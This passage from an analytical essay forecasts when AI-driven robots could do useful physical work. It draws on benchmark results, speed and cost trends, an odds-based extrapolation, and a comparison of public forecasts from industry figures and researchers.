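The models could make at most 40 moves per attempt, and each attempt earned a score from 0 to 100% for partial progress. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4%. Across the models that set records from July to October 2026, the best score doubled every 53.9 days.

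That doubling time depends on a near tie. Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.13 percentage points, far too little to show which was better. When the researchers resampled their results to estimate the uncertainty, Argon set a record in 45% of the samples, and the doubling time in those was around 53 days. In the rest, Argon dropped out of the trend and the doubling time was around 42 days. With 120 attempts per combination, chance alone can change the estimated rate of progress by about a quarter.

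GPT-6 Astra also graded every attempt from video, including its own. It may judge fairly whether one bowl is on another, but a forecaster should want people to check a sample of its grades, especially those for partial progress.

### New objects and successive models

A test with familiar objects can make a robot look much more capable than it is. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) criticises older benchmarks such as LIBERO because training and testing often take place in nearly identical scenes. Scores soon approach the maximum and show little about how a robot would do elsewhere. RoboLab uses 120 simulated tasks to test models trained only on recordings of real robots.

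Yang and colleagues ran three of Physical Intelligence's models through the same tasks. The results are the kind of series a forecast needs.

| Model | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 5.0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 13.5% |

A forecaster who extended the overall rate would underestimate how hard complex tasks are. All 120 tasks also consist mainly of picking things up and putting them down, so the series can't provide a date for plumbing.

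*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of difficulty, across 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Twelve of the simulated tasks test generalisation with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and target objects, and with up to 25 other objects cluttering the table. For the real tasks, the researchers standardised the lighting, layout and how staff reset the scene. Developers can submit a model remotely, so a model from 2028 could face nearly the same test as one from 2026.

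Forecasters of AI progress in software often measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. The research organisation METR, for example, estimates how long each task takes a human expert and tracks the length that AI can handle at a given success rate. The closest equivalent for robots seems to be *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 138 simulated tasks with between 1 and 10 subgoals. Every task either extends a shorter task in the same scene or has a longer version, so researchers can see at what length a system starts to fail. If they repeated the test on each new model, they could measure how quickly that length grows. But a subgoal may take a person two seconds or two minutes, so the number of subgoals is only a rough measure of task length. The simulation also pauses while the system computes, so even an hour of computation does not lower its score.

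Some benchmarks rank models in a tournament. In RoboArena, volunteers compare two robot models at a time, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this approach because individual robot tests are expensive and a tournament needs fewer of them. The ratings show which model is better, but not whether either is good enough for a job. They are also open to abuse. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to assess models for RoboArena often didn't complete all their evaluations.

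### Rivals, clocks and human help

The October tests by Leet and colleagues did not compare general-purpose models with a VLA or a person. They show that the models are improving quickly, but not how far they are behind a specialised robot or a worker. RoboDojo's leaderboard allows a comparison with VLAs, but the conditions were unequal because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot models never received. One person could be timed on all six of Robocurve's tasks in an afternoon, and every forecast about replacing human work depends on that comparison.

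Robocurve measured the full time, including thinking and movement. It divided the number of subtasks, such as getting one object into the safe, by the total hours, including time spent on failed attempts.

| Model and service | Average score | Subtasks per hour | Model cost per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ordinary service | 42.5% | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| Astra, "ultrafast" service | about 45% | 54.4 | $4.51 |
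| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 38.2% | 35.5 | $1.22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4% | 7.1 | $0.97 |

The two Astra rows are a rare direct measurement of the effect of faster service on a robot. With faster service, the robot completed 1.7 times as many subtasks per hour, at 2.7 times the cost per subtask. Argon had the best score, but its robot was the slowest. It sometimes left the arms in a pose that strained them for so long that one overheated and ended the attempt. Nobody has built a robot with both Argon's score and Astra's speed, so a forecast that combines them would overstate what existing robots can do.

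Human help can also make a robot seem more independent than it is. If a robot needs two minutes of help every 20 minutes, one person can look after at most ten robots, even if every job eventually gets done. Rivière and Denain cite a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Loki Robotics, by contrast, has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for months, but says that many unusual situations required a remote operator. Forecasters need the number of interventions per hour, but few published tests include it.

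### Records from paying customers

The strongest evidence comes from customers who keep paying. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. That is far more evidence than any benchmark provides, but it applies only to folding towels.

Public records on humanoid robots will also be available soon, because Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, listed its shares in November 2026 and will now report to investors every quarter. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026), a Bloomberg column, describes the company's contracts for 1,000 robots at about $100,000 each per year. The robots go to customers in the first half of 2027. Each needs nine minutes of charging for every 90 minutes of work.

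If such a robot works around the clock all year, apart from charging, it costs about $12.60 an hour. To compete with a person who earns $20 an hour, it has to work at least 63% as fast. At a third of the person's speed, it would cost about $38 to do what the person does in an hour, and robots at the slower end could manage only a tenth. A customer may therefore decide not to renew the contract because the robot is too slow, even if speed isn't what keeps robots in the laboratory.

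Robot sales are weaker evidence than the hours that robots work for customers, which a sound forecast would count. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this figure speculative because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing rather than for work.

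### From test results to a range of dates

Suppose a small manufacturer wants a two-armed robot for jobs like the six in Robocurve's October results. The manufacturer requires an average score of 99%, at least a quarter of a person's speed, and a total cost no higher than a person's.

Robocurve didn't time any people, so this estimate assumes the same human pace and wage as for the block, which come to 5 seconds and 2.8 cents per subtask. The robot then has to complete 180 subtasks an hour. If the robot itself costs $2 an hour, or 1.1 cents per subtask, that leaves 1.7 cents for the model. The starting point is Astra on the ordinary service, released at the start of September 2026.

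The score can't simply keep doubling. One more doubling would take the record from 48.4% to about 97%, and the next would take it to 194%. It is better to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of success to failure, which have no upper limit. If the odds double every $D$ weeks or months, going from a score of $p_0$ to $p_1$ takes

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Going from 42.5% to 99% takes about seven doublings of the odds. The fast case assumes five weeks per doubling, Playground's recent pace for the leading model's odds of beating π0. XDOF's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra imply a similar pace, just under six weeks. The slow case assumes five months per doubling, Playground's pace for dedicated robot models.

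The fast case uses Robocurve's fitted trends for speed and cost, in which subtasks per hour double every 45 days and the cost per subtask halves every 23 days. The slow case assumes speed doubles every year and the model's cost falls by a factor of five every year.

| Condition | Astra in September 2026 | Required | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 42.5% | 99% | May 2027 | August 2029 |
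| Subtasks per hour | 31.5 | 180 | December 2026 | March 2029 |
| Model cost per subtask | $1.67 | 1.7 cents | February 2027 | July 2029 |

The robot has to meet all three conditions, so the range runs from May 2027 to August 2029. Skill rather than speed determines both ends of the range. A date of about 2029 is therefore reasonable, though late in that range.

The true range is wider. The fitted speed trend rests on four record-setting results and the cost trend on three, all from one summer, and Leet and colleagues call both estimates exploratory. The three conditions may also have to be met one after another. If the cost starts to fall only after a model can do the job, the range becomes October 2027 to the middle of 2032. If the robot costs $35 an hour instead of $2, it adds 19 cents per subtask at the required speed, so the system never matches the person's cost, even with a free model.

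Some obstacles might not follow the trend. With all nine models at their best settings, only 6 of 180 attempts at the bottle task got even one bottle upright, and none got two. The bottles were so far from the robot that grasping them in place left its arms almost fully stretched, with few ways to turn a bottle upright. A better model might move the bottles closer first, but Leet and colleagues consider it unclear whether even a larger budget of moves would make success reliable. If that task stays unsolved, the average over six tasks can't come close to 99%. The example also doesn't cover unfamiliar objects or another workshop, which would need a separate test and could easily add years.

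The same method produces a testable short-term prediction. In March 2027, the best models should score about 96% on Robocurve's tasks in the fast case and about 63% in the slow case. Even 120 attempts would be enough to distinguish the two. The evidence so far is mixed. Argon barely improved on Opus 5.5's September score, while GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's success rate on XDOF's tasks.

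### Current forecasts

Few public forecasts come with this much detail. The table converts some of them to calendar years.

| Forecaster | Date | What should happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing, August 2026 | 2028–29, or 2031–36 at the slowest | a "ChatGPT moment" for robots |
| Wang Xingxing, October 2026 | 2027–28 | the same |
| Playground | late 2027 | the top system finishes nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark |
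| Leading AI laboratories, according to Robocurve's founders | 2028 | general-purpose robotics |
| Robocurve, according to its critics | about 2029 | useful physical work |
| Benjie Holson | about 2032 or later | home robots |

Wang founded Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the Go2 and the G1. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports both of his forecasts. He shortened the first forecast after GPT-6 came out, and said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". He also has an obvious interest in optimism. Unitree's shares closed 460% higher on their first day of trading, the day before his August forecast.

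Wang's forecast has a threshold, which most forecasts lack. Robots should complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings when told what to do. That requires transfer, the main bottleneck in Epoch AI's assessment. But a robot could meet the threshold with an overall success rate of only 64% if it failed every task in the other fifth of settings. Astra scored 30.5% on RoboDojo's generalisation tasks, and reaching 64% would require two doublings of the odds of success, which would take between ten weeks and ten months at the two paces in the example. Wang's date is therefore plausible for a benchmark, though RoboDojo's simulated tables are a much narrower test than 80% of unfamiliar settings. His threshold doesn't cover speed, cost or human help, and he acknowledges that Unitree hasn't deployed its robots widely because they still aren't efficient or versatile enough.

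Playground's forecast meets more of the requirements than any other in the table. It specifies a benchmark and a success rate, and it is based on repeated tests of successive models, including dedicated robot models. Its main weakness is that it measured the recent pace over a short period. The laboratories' target for 2028 has no threshold, so they could declare success with almost any robot. The 2029 date, as critics describe it, has the same problem.

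Forecasts vary most for homes. In *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), The Economist expects humanoids sooner than most people do and suggests that homes may be their first destination. Epoch AI's analysts consider warehouses the clearest near-term market, and Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. That figure dates from April, before Astra. The Economist could be right, because a household can tolerate a slow robot that sometimes drops laundry. But homes also require the most transfer, so evidence for an early date would have to come from many homes that were new to the robot.

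Robots will do a large share of physical work only some time after any of these dates, because manufacturers have to build them first. Denain and Rivière consider a case in which robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create huge demand. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, and the supply of precision gears also limits production. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million humanoids would do only a small fraction of it that year.
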